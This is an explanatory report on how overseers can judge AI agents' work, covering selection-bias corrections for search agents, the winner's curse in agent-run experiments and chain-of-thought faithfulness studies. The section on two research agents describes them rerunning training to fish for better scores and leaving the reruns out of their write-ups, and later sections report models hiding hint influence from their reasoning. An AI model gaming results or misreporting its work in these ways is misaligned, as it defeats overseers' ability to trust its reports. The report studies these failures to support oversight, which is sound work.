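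| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On the medical questions, the correction without shrinkage did worse than no correction. Its weights remove bias on average, but with four documents per search, the noise they added increased the error more than removing bias reduced it. With shrinkage, the error was 9.2% lower than for the plain average of the documents read, and the effect of order was 39.4% lower.

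For the public agent, the error fell by 60.1% and the effect of order by 87.2%, but most of this improvement came from the predictions. Using only the prediction and ignoring everything the agent read would have reduced the error by 58.0% and the effect of order by 100%. The effect of order is necessarily half as large for CESS as for the correction without shrinkage, because λ was 0.5 and the prediction does not depend on order.

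Xiao and colleagues compared CESS with a simpler shrinkage method in 28 settings to separate the benefit of the weights from that of shrinkage. When they tuned both methods to the same error, CESS depended less on order in 10 settings, and there was no detectable difference in the other 18. When they tuned both to the same dependence on order, CESS had lower error in 3 settings and higher error in 10.

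Results were similar for longer searches on PERSPECTRUM, of up to ten rounds. CESS had an error of 0.310, compared with 0.411 for the average of the documents read. But a rule that moved this average three quarters of the way toward the typical result for other questions had an error of 0.243. CESS also put the evidence in the wrong category (for, against or neutral) in 52% of cases, compared with 42% for the plain average. Its predictions were poor in this test, with the same value for every document on a question. Removing the selection weights alone barely changed the error (0.307) but raised the effect of order from 0.161 to 0.435. The weights therefore made the estimate less dependent on the ranking, but not more accurate.

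Even a perfect estimate would give only the average of the pool's scores. The medical scores record whether an outcome rose or fell, not by how much or whether patients benefited. They also count a small study as much as a large one. The datasets supplied the score of each document the agent opened, but in practice someone would have to score them.

### Why a corrected estimate cannot measure the effect of a search policy

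An overseer may also want to know how much an agent's search policy (its rules for choosing queries and documents and for deciding when to stop) changes what it reads. Suppose a different ranking reverses the probabilities in the ten-document example, so that the agent favors opposing documents. The expected score of what it reads changes from 0.6 to −0.6, but after weighting, the expected estimate is 0 under both rankings. Comparing the corrected estimates would therefore not reveal, on average, the 1.2-point change in the score of what the agent reads.

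Xiao and colleagues prove this in general. If an estimate has the same expected value under every policy, the expected difference between the estimates for two policies is zero, whatever the policies' real effects. An overseer would therefore be wrong to take a small corrected difference as evidence that ranking hardly matters.

Measuring the effect requires running the agent under both policies. Xiao and colleagues did this with 200 medical questions and two models. They tested all four combinations of document choice (the agent's own or random) and stopping rule (the agent's own or a fixed ten rounds). Repeating each combination three times gave 4,800 runs. The measured effect of document choice was fairly consistent across repetitions (0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but the effect of the stopping rule was not (0.10).

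The differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects of document choice, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models. When every run used the same sequence of queries, the correlations fell to −0.03 and 0.09. The theorem follows from algebra, but it applies to an estimate that is exactly right on average. The runs show that CESS with shrinkage has much the same limitation.

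An overseer can also reweight complete runs from the old policy to represent the new one. For each step, the overseer divides the new policy's probability of taking it by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios to get the run's weight, as in the formulas in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026). These weights can become enormous. A run of twenty steps, each 1.5 times as likely under the new policy, gets a weight of about 3,325. *OTROPE* (2026) notes that the necessary probabilities are often unavailable for models that outsiders can use only through a company's interface. Running both policies is usually simpler than reweighting.

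### Documents the agent could not reach

If a document has no chance of selection, no weight can represent it. CESS then gives an interval instead of a single estimate. Let ρ be the share of the pool that the agent could not reach and θ₊ the average score of the rest. The unreachable documents could all score −1 or all score +1, so the pool average lies between

(1 − ρ) · θ₊ − ρ and (1 − ρ) · θ₊ + ρ

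If 30% of the documents are out of reach and the others average 0.4, the reachable part contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to the average for the whole pool. The unreachable part can raise or lower that by at most 0.3, so the true average is between −0.02 and 0.58, and the overseer cannot quite rule out that the pool as a whole counts against the claim. The overseer could be sure of the direction only if the reachable average were above 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. If half of the pool is out of reach, the direction remains uncertain even when the reachable documents are unanimous, because the other half could cancel them exactly.

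These limits assume that the overseer knows the reachable average. In practice it is itself an estimate, which makes the interval wider.

The interval is almost uninformative for an agent that always opens the top result. When Xiao and colleagues simulated an agent with no randomness in its choices, it could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The interval contained the true average in all 16,000 simulated cases, but its average width was 1.93 on a scale only 2 wide.

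The overseer can narrow the interval by assuming that the unread documents resemble the ones the agent read, but that assumption can be wrong. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) gives an example in which an analyst sees only 0.1, 0 and 0.2 out of six values between 0 and 1. Without assumptions, the average of all six lies between 0.05 and 0.55. Assuming that the average of the hidden values is within 0.2 of the average of the visible ones narrows this range to between 0.05 and 0.2, which excludes the true average of 0.417. The analyst could calculate how likely such a large gap between the visible and hidden values was if the three visible values had been drawn at random, but an overseer can't do this when an agent chooses what to read.

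### The open web

On the open web, an overseer knows neither the pool nor the probabilities. Xiao and colleagues limit their claims to a pool fixed in advance. *UniACE* (2026) points out that live searches are also hard to repeat, because web pages change, move or disappear.

Researchers who compare search agents often use a fixed collection of documents instead. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 100,195 documents for 830 BrowseComp questions. OpenAI's o3 model searched for pages that supported the known answers, people checked them and added others, and Google searches supplied misleading pages. A fixed collection makes experiments repeatable, but this one is itself a product of searches. An overseer who corrected an agent's reading to match it would recover the average of what those searches found. *CORE* (2026) also tests agents on ClimbMix, a web collection of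 400 billion tokens that its makers assembled independently of the questions, which avoids this problem.

Recovering the probability that an agent would open each document is harder. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyzed 14.44 million search requests from agents and could replay the queries to see what the search engine returned, but the logs did not contain the agents' prompts, memory or rules for choosing what to do next. An overseer could run the same agent many times and count how often it opens each document. However, a document with a 1% chance of being opened in each run would still have a 37% chance of never being opened in a hundred runs.

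A statistical model can estimate the probabilities from recorded features, but *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) warns that this introduces bias. In a simulation by Xiao and colleagues, estimated probabilities worked as well as exact ones, but λ was only 0.05, so the probabilities hardly affected the result. Features that predict selection can also leave much of it unexplained. The measure of difficulty that Pan and Pan used, for example, explained only 22% to 43% of the gap between correctly answered problems and all problems. Weights based on that measure would probably leave most of the gap.

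An overseer who cannot estimate the selection probabilities may still be willing to assume a limit on how unequal they were. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes a method by Aronow and Lee that assumes no item was more than γ times as likely to be selected as any other. The method finds the lowest and highest weighted averages consistent with that limit. Suppose an agent reads eight documents that support a claim, scored +1, and two that oppose it, scored −1, for an unweighted average of 0.6. If γ is 4, as in the ten-document example, the lowest average comes from counting each opposing document four times, which gives (8 − 8)/16 = 0. Counting each supporting document four times gives the highest, 0.88. If γ is 9, the range is −0.38 to 0.95.

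The result depends on a limit that the overseer has to guess, and no finite limit allows for documents that had no chance of being selected. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) narrows such ranges with known facts about the population, such as survey response rates. For medical questions, a clinical trial registry could provide similar facts, such as how many trials exist.

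People who screen documents for systematic reviews have developed ways to estimate how many relevant ones they have missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a method for estimating population size. In its standard form, the estimated number of unseen items is f₁²/(2·f₂), where f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If repeated searches find 28 relevant documents, 12 of them once and 6 twice, the estimate is 144/12 = 12 unseen documents, or 30% of an estimated total of 40. The overseer could use this share as ρ in the interval. But the estimate tends to be too low when some documents are much harder to find than others, so the true interval may be wider.

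The overseer can also read some of the documents that the agent skipped. Reviewers sample unexamined documents in this way to estimate how many relevant ones remain. According to *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023), this estimate is sensitive to the estimated share of relevant documents among them. A random sample needs no record of the agent's probabilities. In the ten-document pool, the average of four documents drawn at random has a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.63 for four weighted draws by the biased agent. On the web, the overseer can draw such a sample only from pages that some search has returned.

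## What happens when an agent chooses its own tests and reports its best results?

An overseer of a search agent can read some of the documents the agent skipped. When an agent does research by experiment, the overseer has no results to check for the tests that nobody ran. The agent chooses which experiments to run and which results to show before the overseer sees its report. If it chooses experiments poorly, it can fill the report with accurate results that don't bear on the question. It can also make a useless method look like an improvement by reporting results selectively.

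### Tests that a wrong guess will pass

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied how people choose tests. He showed them the numbers 2-4-6, said that these fit a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear "yes" both times and grow more confident in the wrong rule. Trying 1-2-3 would expose the mistake.

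Bayes' rule shows why the first two tests don't help. Let H be the favored rule and R its rival:

P(H | result) / P(R | result) = P(H) / P(R) × P(result | H) / P(result | R)

Both rules predict a "yes" for 8-10-12, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds between them don't change, however many such triples the person tries. The test can still eliminate a third rule, such as "all numbers are below 7". For 1-2-3, H predicts "no" and R predicts "yes", so a "yes" eliminates H.

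Real experiments are noisier, but the same calculation applies. Suppose an agent credits a gain to its new training objective, but it also trained the model for longer, which might be the real cause. The probability of a gain on another dataset is 0.95 if the objective is the cause and 0.90 if the longer training is. Ten gains in a row then multiply the odds in favor of the objective by only (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, or 1.7. A single run with the old objective and the longer training would be far more informative.

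Of Wason's 29 participants, six named the right rule at their first attempt and 21 had named it by the end. The six had tried an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for each one that agreed with it. For the people whose first answer was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

### Language models on the same task

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave this task to language models. Each game began with a triple that fit four different rules, including the hidden one. On each of up to 45 turns, the model guessed the rule, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fit the hidden rule. The researchers converted each guess into a short program that checked whether the next triple fit the guess. If it did, the triple was a confirming test. They ran 80 games for each combination of model and instruction. They count eleven models but tested only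 eight, because three Qwen3 models are counted twice, once with a reasoning stage before each answer and once without.

The table gives percentages. The share of confirming tests is calculated from the published ratios. The last two columns show how often the models found the rule when given instructions designed to reduce confirmation bias in people.

| Model | Confirming tests | Found the rule | With "Think in Opposites" | With "Dual Goal" |
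|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning stage* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58 | 23 | 29 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 33 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 21 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| *With reasoning stage* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 21 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84 | 34 | 48 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88 | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76 | 35 | 46 | 50 |
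| QwQ-32B | 74 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 73 | 78 | 78 |

Every model mostly ran confirming tests. Within each of the two groups, including the runs with special instructions, those with fewer confirming tests tended to find the rule more often. But confirming tests can't fully explain failure, because all three Qwen3 models ran more of them with the reasoning stage on than with it off, and also found the rule more often.

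A confirming test can still refute the guess if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, as Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge. They consider this a minor problem because their hidden rules are generally broad, but one of their example sets includes both "all prime numbers" and "contains a prime". If the hidden rule is the first and the model guesses the second, the triple 4-7-9 fits the guess but gets a "no". The share of confirming tests therefore somewhat overstates the share of uninformative tests.

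The "Think in Opposites" instruction is for the model to pick one property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. The "Dual Goal" instruction is to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. The MED triples are the ones that break the DAX rule. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a triple outside the guessed rule no longer looks like a failure.

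According to the paper's abstract, such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the six models with a reasoning stage. For the other five, the average rose from 19% to 25% with "Think in Opposites" and fell to 13% with "Dual Goal". The instructions may also work partly in ways other than improving the choice of tests. "Think in Opposites" raised QwQ-32B's success rate by nine points, while its share of confirming tests hardly changed.

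Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples of the improved behavior so that the models would test their guesses without a special prompt. The fine-tuned models did better on a different rule-finding task and were better at correcting their own wrong solutions to math problems. All the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to the agents that now do research.

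Every "yes" is still true, and the agent picks each triple before it knows the answer. The fault is more like a one-sided search for documents, and an overseer can look for it by asking what the rival explanation would have predicted for each experiment.

### The best of twenty runs

Choosing among results that already exist is different, because the choice can then depend on luck. Suppose an agent trains a model 20 times with the same method, changing only the random starting values. The method's true average accuracy is 70%, and the scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the agent reports only its best run, it will report 71.9% on average. The agent reports that score correctly, but a repeat run would probably score lower, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

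For m independent runs with normally distributed noise, the expected excess of the best one over the true mean is

σ · ∫ x · m · f(x) · F(x)^(m−1) dx

where f is the standard normal density and F(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. F(x)^(m−1) is the probability that all the other runs score lower. With m = 20, the integral is 1.87.

This formula requires equally good runs and a simple rule of taking the maximum. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derived a limit that covers any way of choosing. Let φ₁, …, φₘ be the results an analyst could report, with true means μ₁, …, μₘ, and let T be the number of the one that the analyst does report. If the noise in each result has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

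|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ · √(2 · I(T; φ))

I(T; φ), the mutual information between the choice and the results, measures how much the choice depends on the noise. It is given here in natural-log units. When an agent picks the best of 20 equally good runs, the results completely determine the choice, and each run is equally likely to win. The mutual information is therefore log 20, or 3.00, and the limit is √5.99 = 2.45 standard deviations.

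| Number of runs | Expected excess of the best | Russo and Zou's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 1.79σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 2.45σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

Most of the damage comes early. Going from 20 runs to 1,000 adds less to the excess than going from one run to 20.

The limit is more useful when the choice depends only partly on noise. If one of the 20 runs uses a much better method, it might win 98% of the time when the experiment is repeated, with one other run winning the rest. The mutual information is then at most 0.098, and the bias at most 0.44σ. If the 20 runs are equally good, picking at random from the top five instead of taking the best lowers the limit from 2.45σ to 1.67σ.

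Russo and Zou also count results that the analyst could have reported but never calculated. In one of their examples, an analyst looks for a gene that correlates with weight change. The analyst has data on 2,000 genes, can measure the change over any of three periods, and picks the period after looking at a chart of the data. The analyst then compares genes only within that period, but could have reported any of 6,000 results. An AI agent that chooses a metric or a dataset after seeing its first scores also increases the number of results it could have reported, even if its report describes only one comparison.

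### What two research agents did with their runs

A real case comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organization Epoch AI. Two agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that beat a strong baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI measured their work against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper, and the agents had no internet access.

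Both agents struggled to make progress and began to repeat nearly identical training runs. *Beyond fabrication*, a study of numbers in agents' papers by Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), adds that they submitted the best result for each dataset. This overstates a method more than submitting the best single run would. Suppose there are 20 runs on four datasets, and each score has independent noise of size σ. The run with the best average would overstate the method by 0.93σ, because averaging four scores halves the noise. Taking the best score on each dataset overstates it by the full 1.87σ, and the scores may come from different runs.

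The transcripts show that both agents recognized that repeating runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which is pursuing a high score in ways that defeat the task's purpose, but they leave open how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

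After correction, Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO on a generous reading and 15% after correction, apparently because Sol copied earlier methods it had access to. The drop reflects more than the winner's curse, because Owen and Bye also adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. The test covered only two agents and one target technique, so it can't show how common the practice is.

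The write-ups also misled by describing the new mechanisms in detail, although these mechanisms did little, and by barely acknowledging the existing work they came from. The choice of tests matters here because good scores for the whole system could come entirely from its other parts. Showing that a new part helped requires a run with that part removed.

### Fresh runs, fixed plans and full logs

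The simplest remedy is to measure the winning run again. Luck in the first measurement helped decide which run won, but it doesn't affect the second measurement. The mutual information between the choice and the new result is therefore zero, so the choice doesn't bias the new result.

A fresh test set removes luck in the test questions but not luck in training, because the winning run may really have produced a better model than the method usually does. If training and test questions contribute equally and independently to the variance, a fresh test set halves the expected excess of the best of 20 runs, from 1.87σ to 0.93σ. The new score is fair for that one model but still overstates how well the method usually does, and only new training runs will correct that. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong about agents that try to speed up the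 training of an image classifier, reports scores from 200 runs of each solution. The average of 200 runs has a standard error of only 0.07σ, so even if an agent picked the best of 20 equally good solutions by that average, the expected excess would be 0.13σ.

It also works for the agent to commit, before seeing any scores, to reporting either the first run or the average of all 20. Both have an expected value equal to the true mean, but the average is more precise, with a standard error of 0.22σ rather than σ. The plan has to specify the metric, the datasets and the number of runs, and prevent the agent from quietly starting again after a poor result.

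An overseer who sees only the reported score cannot tell whether it is the best of 20 runs or the result of a single run. With a full log of runs, the overseer can correct for this by averaging all 20 scores. The log should come from the system that runs the experiments, since an agent may leave runs out of its own account, as Sol did.

A reported number can be genuine and still mislead an overseer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 agent-written papers and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the value somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these. The researchers recommend asking which run produced a number, and built a program that can often answer this. But if an agent reports only the best of 20 runs, its number would still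 pass that check, because it does come from the run it describes. The overseer also needs to know how many other runs there were.

These remedies don't improve the choice of experiments. An agent can publish its plan, log every run and repeat every measurement, and still run only tests that a rival explanation would also pass.

### How the winner's curse differs from a collider

Unlike the winner's curse, which inflates a single number, collider bias creates an association between two features, and it can do so even if every number is exactly right. Suppose an agent tries many configurations in which network size and the amount of training data are unrelated, and increasing either one improves the score. If a larger network and more data each add the same amount to a run's chance of being reported, as in the hotel program's adding selector, the two settings are negatively associated among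 the reported runs. A reader might conclude that they don't work well together, even though the agent's choice of runs produced the pattern.

Repeating the reported runs would correct their scores, but the association between their settings would remain because the repeated runs use the same settings. Averaging each score over four times as many independent measurements would halve the winner's curse, but it might not weaken the association. The full log addresses both problems because it includes the runs that the agent left out.

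## Does written reasoning show why a model chose its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers read this text, called a chain of thought, to find out why a model answered as it did. Like an agent's report of its experiments, the text includes only some of what it could have. A model that has already settled on an answer may write down only the points that support it, rather than the points on both sides that it might list while still deciding. Researchers call this post-hoc rationalization, and it is hard to spot because every reason in the text can be true.

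### How much a convincing case is worth

Suppose a reader knows that a model is right on 60% of questions of a certain kind. The model answers one of them and makes a convincing case. Let a be the probability that it makes a convincing case when it is right, and b the probability that it does so when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

P(right | convincing case) = 0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4b)

Suppose a reader starts with 0.6 confidence that the model's answer is right. If the model argues convincingly 95% of the time whether its answer is right or wrong, a convincing argument leaves that confidence at 0.6. If it argues convincingly 95% of the time when right and 50% when wrong, a convincing argument raises confidence to 0.57/0.77, or 0.74, and a weak one lowers it to 0.13. How strongly a convincing argument supports an answer therefore depends on how much harder it is for the model to argue convincingly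 for a wrong answer, and a reader can't judge that from one argument.

An answer can be right even if the model settled on it before writing any reasoning. The model may already know the fact and then explain it well. Readers should trust such an answer as far as the model's track record warrants, but the explanation is no reason to trust it more.

Rationalization is easy to confuse with omission, in which the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that an expert favors option B, and the model is influenced by this but argues for B without mentioning the expert, which is omission. The model may have settled on B first and looked for reasons afterwards, which would also be rationalization. Or the expert's opinion may have drawn its attention to real arguments for B, which then led to the answer. To tell these two cases apart, researchers need to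 know whether the answer came before the reasons and whether the model would have given different reasons for another answer.

### Hints that change the answer

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models often followed the cue and wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When adding a hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint was often below 20%.

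Both studies show that written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of rationalization inside three open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B). The models answered four sets of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once for each option with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply in which the model itself seemed to have chosen the option, or a tag in the prompt's formatting that marked the option as correct.

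They called an answer motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when it had the hint, and aligned if it chose that option either way. They called an answer resistant if the model kept its original choice despite a hint for another option. The fake earlier reply produced the most motivated answers and the formatting tag produced the fewest. Hints swayed the model most easily on common-sense questions, and algebra questions had the most resistant answers.

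An overseer who sees only the hinted prompt and the model's answer can tell when the model resisted the hint, but can't tell motivated answers from aligned ones. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared two ways of distinguishing them. The first was a monitor, GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer, and estimated whether the hint had determined the answer. The second was a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers that represent its internal state). They scored both by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen motivated case a higher score than a randomly chosen aligned one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

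Probes that used only activations from before the reasoning began did about as well as the monitor that read all of the reasoning. Probes that used activations from the end of the reasoning beat the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. In a harder test, probes had to distinguish motivated answers from both aligned and resistant ones before the model wrote any reasoning, and their AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

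Another probe predicted which option the hint favored. On general-knowledge questions with an expert hint, the probe in one of Qwen's middle layers was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and right 95% of the time at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the hinted option could also be recovered when the model did not follow the hint, so its presence in the activations doesn't show that it determined the answer.

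### What the probes may have detected

The comparison with the monitor favors the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same model, question set and type of hint. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small model that had only a description of the task. A classifier trained on the reasoning text would be a fairer comparison. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained separate classifiers on text and on activations for a different task, finding security flaws in code, and the two did about equally well (*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*).

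A detector could also do well on this test without detecting rationalization. Suppose each question has four options, the model is right 75% of the time without a hint, and hints for all the other options are equally persuasive. Aligned answers are right 75% of the time. Motivated answers are right only 8% of the time, because they are right only when the model was wrong without the hint and the hint pointed to the correct one of the other three options. A detector that flagged every wrong answer would catch 92% of the motivated cases and wrongly flag 25% of the aligned ones, for an AUC of 0.83. The probes may partly work like this, since the activations of a model that can answer a question probably contain information about the right answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes rely on.

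If a probe can predict a motivated answer before the model writes any reasoning, that is also only limited evidence that the model decided early. The prediction might succeed because the question is hard for the model and the hint is strong. The model could be easy to sway at that point without having settled on an answer.

### What happens when researchers drop the cases that mention the hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin left out responses to expert and formatting hints if the reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". This filter suits their aim of testing whether activations can reveal an influence that the text does not acknowledge, but it also removes the cases that a monitor would find easiest. For example, if the reasoning mentioned the hint in 60 of 100 motivated answers and 20 of 100 aligned ones, a monitor that flagged every mention as motivated would be right in 70%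 of the 200 cases. The filter would leave 40 motivated and 80 aligned answers, none of which would contain that clue. The results therefore can't show how well a monitor would do on all of the model's reasoning.

The filter can also create collider bias, because whether the reasoning mentions the hint may depend on both the hint's influence and an unrelated feature, such as length. Suppose the filter keeps 40% of long motivated responses, 80% of short motivated ones and 90% of aligned ones of either length. By the odds-ratio rule, the filter multiplies the odds ratio between length and motivation by (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.5. If length and motivation were unrelated before the filter, the odds that a long remaining response is motivated would be half the odds for a short one. A probe trained on the remaining responses could learn to use length, and might perform worse once responses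 that mention the hint were included again.

The filter is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the probes also outperformed the monitor on the fake earlier replies, a kind of hint the filter did not apply to.

### Pushing a model toward the other answer

A more direct test is to change the answer a model is heading for without changing the question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible or whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

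The researchers recorded each model's activations just before it began to reason. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations, and how close a new question's activations are to w predicts the model's answer. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task outside the logic problems. For the logic problems, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

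To test whether w also influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every step after the prompt:

new activations = old activations + α·w

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". For comparison, the researchers also made pushes of the same length in random directions at right angles to w. These changed some answers too, since a strong enough push reduces a model to guessing, which changes half of all yes-or-no answers. But pushing along w changed more answers for every model and task, and the difference was largest in the bigger models.

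GPT-5-mini then classified the reasoning that accompanied the changed answers. Some of it supported the new answer with an invented fact, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. For example, one model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible, but after a push toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the stated facts were true but the new answer did not follow from them, which they call non-entailment. As the push grew stronger, more of the reasoning both contained false statements and failed to support the answer.

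Confabulation shows that a push toward an answer can change the reasons a model gives, but not that the model settled on the answer first. The push may have produced a false fact that then led to the answer. In non-entailment, the written facts don't support the new answer, so they can't have led to it, but the model also hadn't chosen them to fit. Neither pattern alone demonstrates rationalization. The push continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may also have changed the answer directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer begins.

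The probe results leave a similar doubt. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified anachronisms correctly 75.2% of the time without reasoning and 87.0% with it, so at least a tenth of its answers must have differed between the two conditions. Yet the probe almost perfectly predicted the answers the model gave after reasoning. The direction may therefore represent a general concept, such as "impossible", that reasoning helps the model apply. Cox and colleagues favor this kind of interpretation.

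In a simpler test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots. At most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need their written reasoning. But reasoning can still change an answer that a model already had. When the researchers substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

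A model's answer can also contradict its reasoning without any interference in the activations. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which a model's reasoning reached the right option but the model then gave the wrong one that a user had pressed for. In 84% of these cases, the model still gave the right letter the highest probability after the reasoning ended and before it answered. An overseer can catch this fault by comparing the reasoning with the answer, but that comparison would not expose reasons chosen to fit the answer.

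### Reasoning written backwards from a known answer

The order is certain when researchers supply the answer themselves. Developers do this to produce training material, because they often have questions with good answers but no reasoning in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer shapes such reasoning. For each position in the text, they calculated how uncertain a model is about the next token, with and without the answer:

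trajectory anchoring = average of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

H is entropy, as in the hotel example. If the answer makes the next token much easier to predict, it is influencing the wording even where the text doesn't mention it. The researchers also measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning (lexical anchoring) and how much easier the reasoning makes the answer to predict (probabilistic anchoring). Sound reasoning should also make the answer somewhat easier to predict, so only an unusually high value of probabilistic anchoring is suspicious.

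Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end lowered lexical anchoring from 41.9 to 40.2 but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5, on scales that Peng and colleagues calibrated with reference texts. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much like people who are asked not to think of a white bear. The measurements don't test that explanation, but they show that an overseer who searches the reasoning for traces of the answer could mistake a worse text for a better one. Having the model first write an outline of steps without results, such as "plan" or "evaluate", lowered all three measures, and trajectory anchoring fell to 33.3.

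This is the clearest evidence that a model given an answer can choose reasons to fit it, although it doesn't show how often models do this when nobody has given them the answer. The evidence of harm is weaker. Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after it was trained on backward reasoning, and to 44.2% after it was trained on reasoning from a model that had learned to write outlines. But the training questions came from a general chat site and contained little advanced mathematics, and the comparison included no model trained on ordinary forward reasoning about the same questions. Peng and colleagues did include such a model in a test of open-ended chat questions, where it scored 45.2 and the model trained on backward reasoning scored 44.0.

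### Keeping only reasoning that reached the right answer

Developers often keep only the reasoning that led to a correct answer and train the next model on it. Training that rewards correct answers has a similar effect. Both methods can reinforce flawed reasoning, because it sometimes reaches the correct answer by luck. *EntroCoT* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses the formula for a geometric mean when the question asks for an ordinary average. If all the numbers are the same, the result is still correct.

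A correct answer is a collider because sound reasoning and luck can each produce it. The two become negatively associated among correct answers, as two diseases can among hospital patients. The table assumes that sound reasoning always succeeds and that luck is independent of it.

| | Moderate, four options | Hard, four options | Hard, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 50% | 5% | 5% |
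| Chance of a lucky answer | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| Correct answers | 62.5% | 28.8% | 6.0% |
| Sound reasoning among correct answers | 80% | 17% | 84% |

The filter raises the share of sound reasoning in every column, but on hard multiple-choice questions, five out of six examples it keeps still have unsound reasoning.

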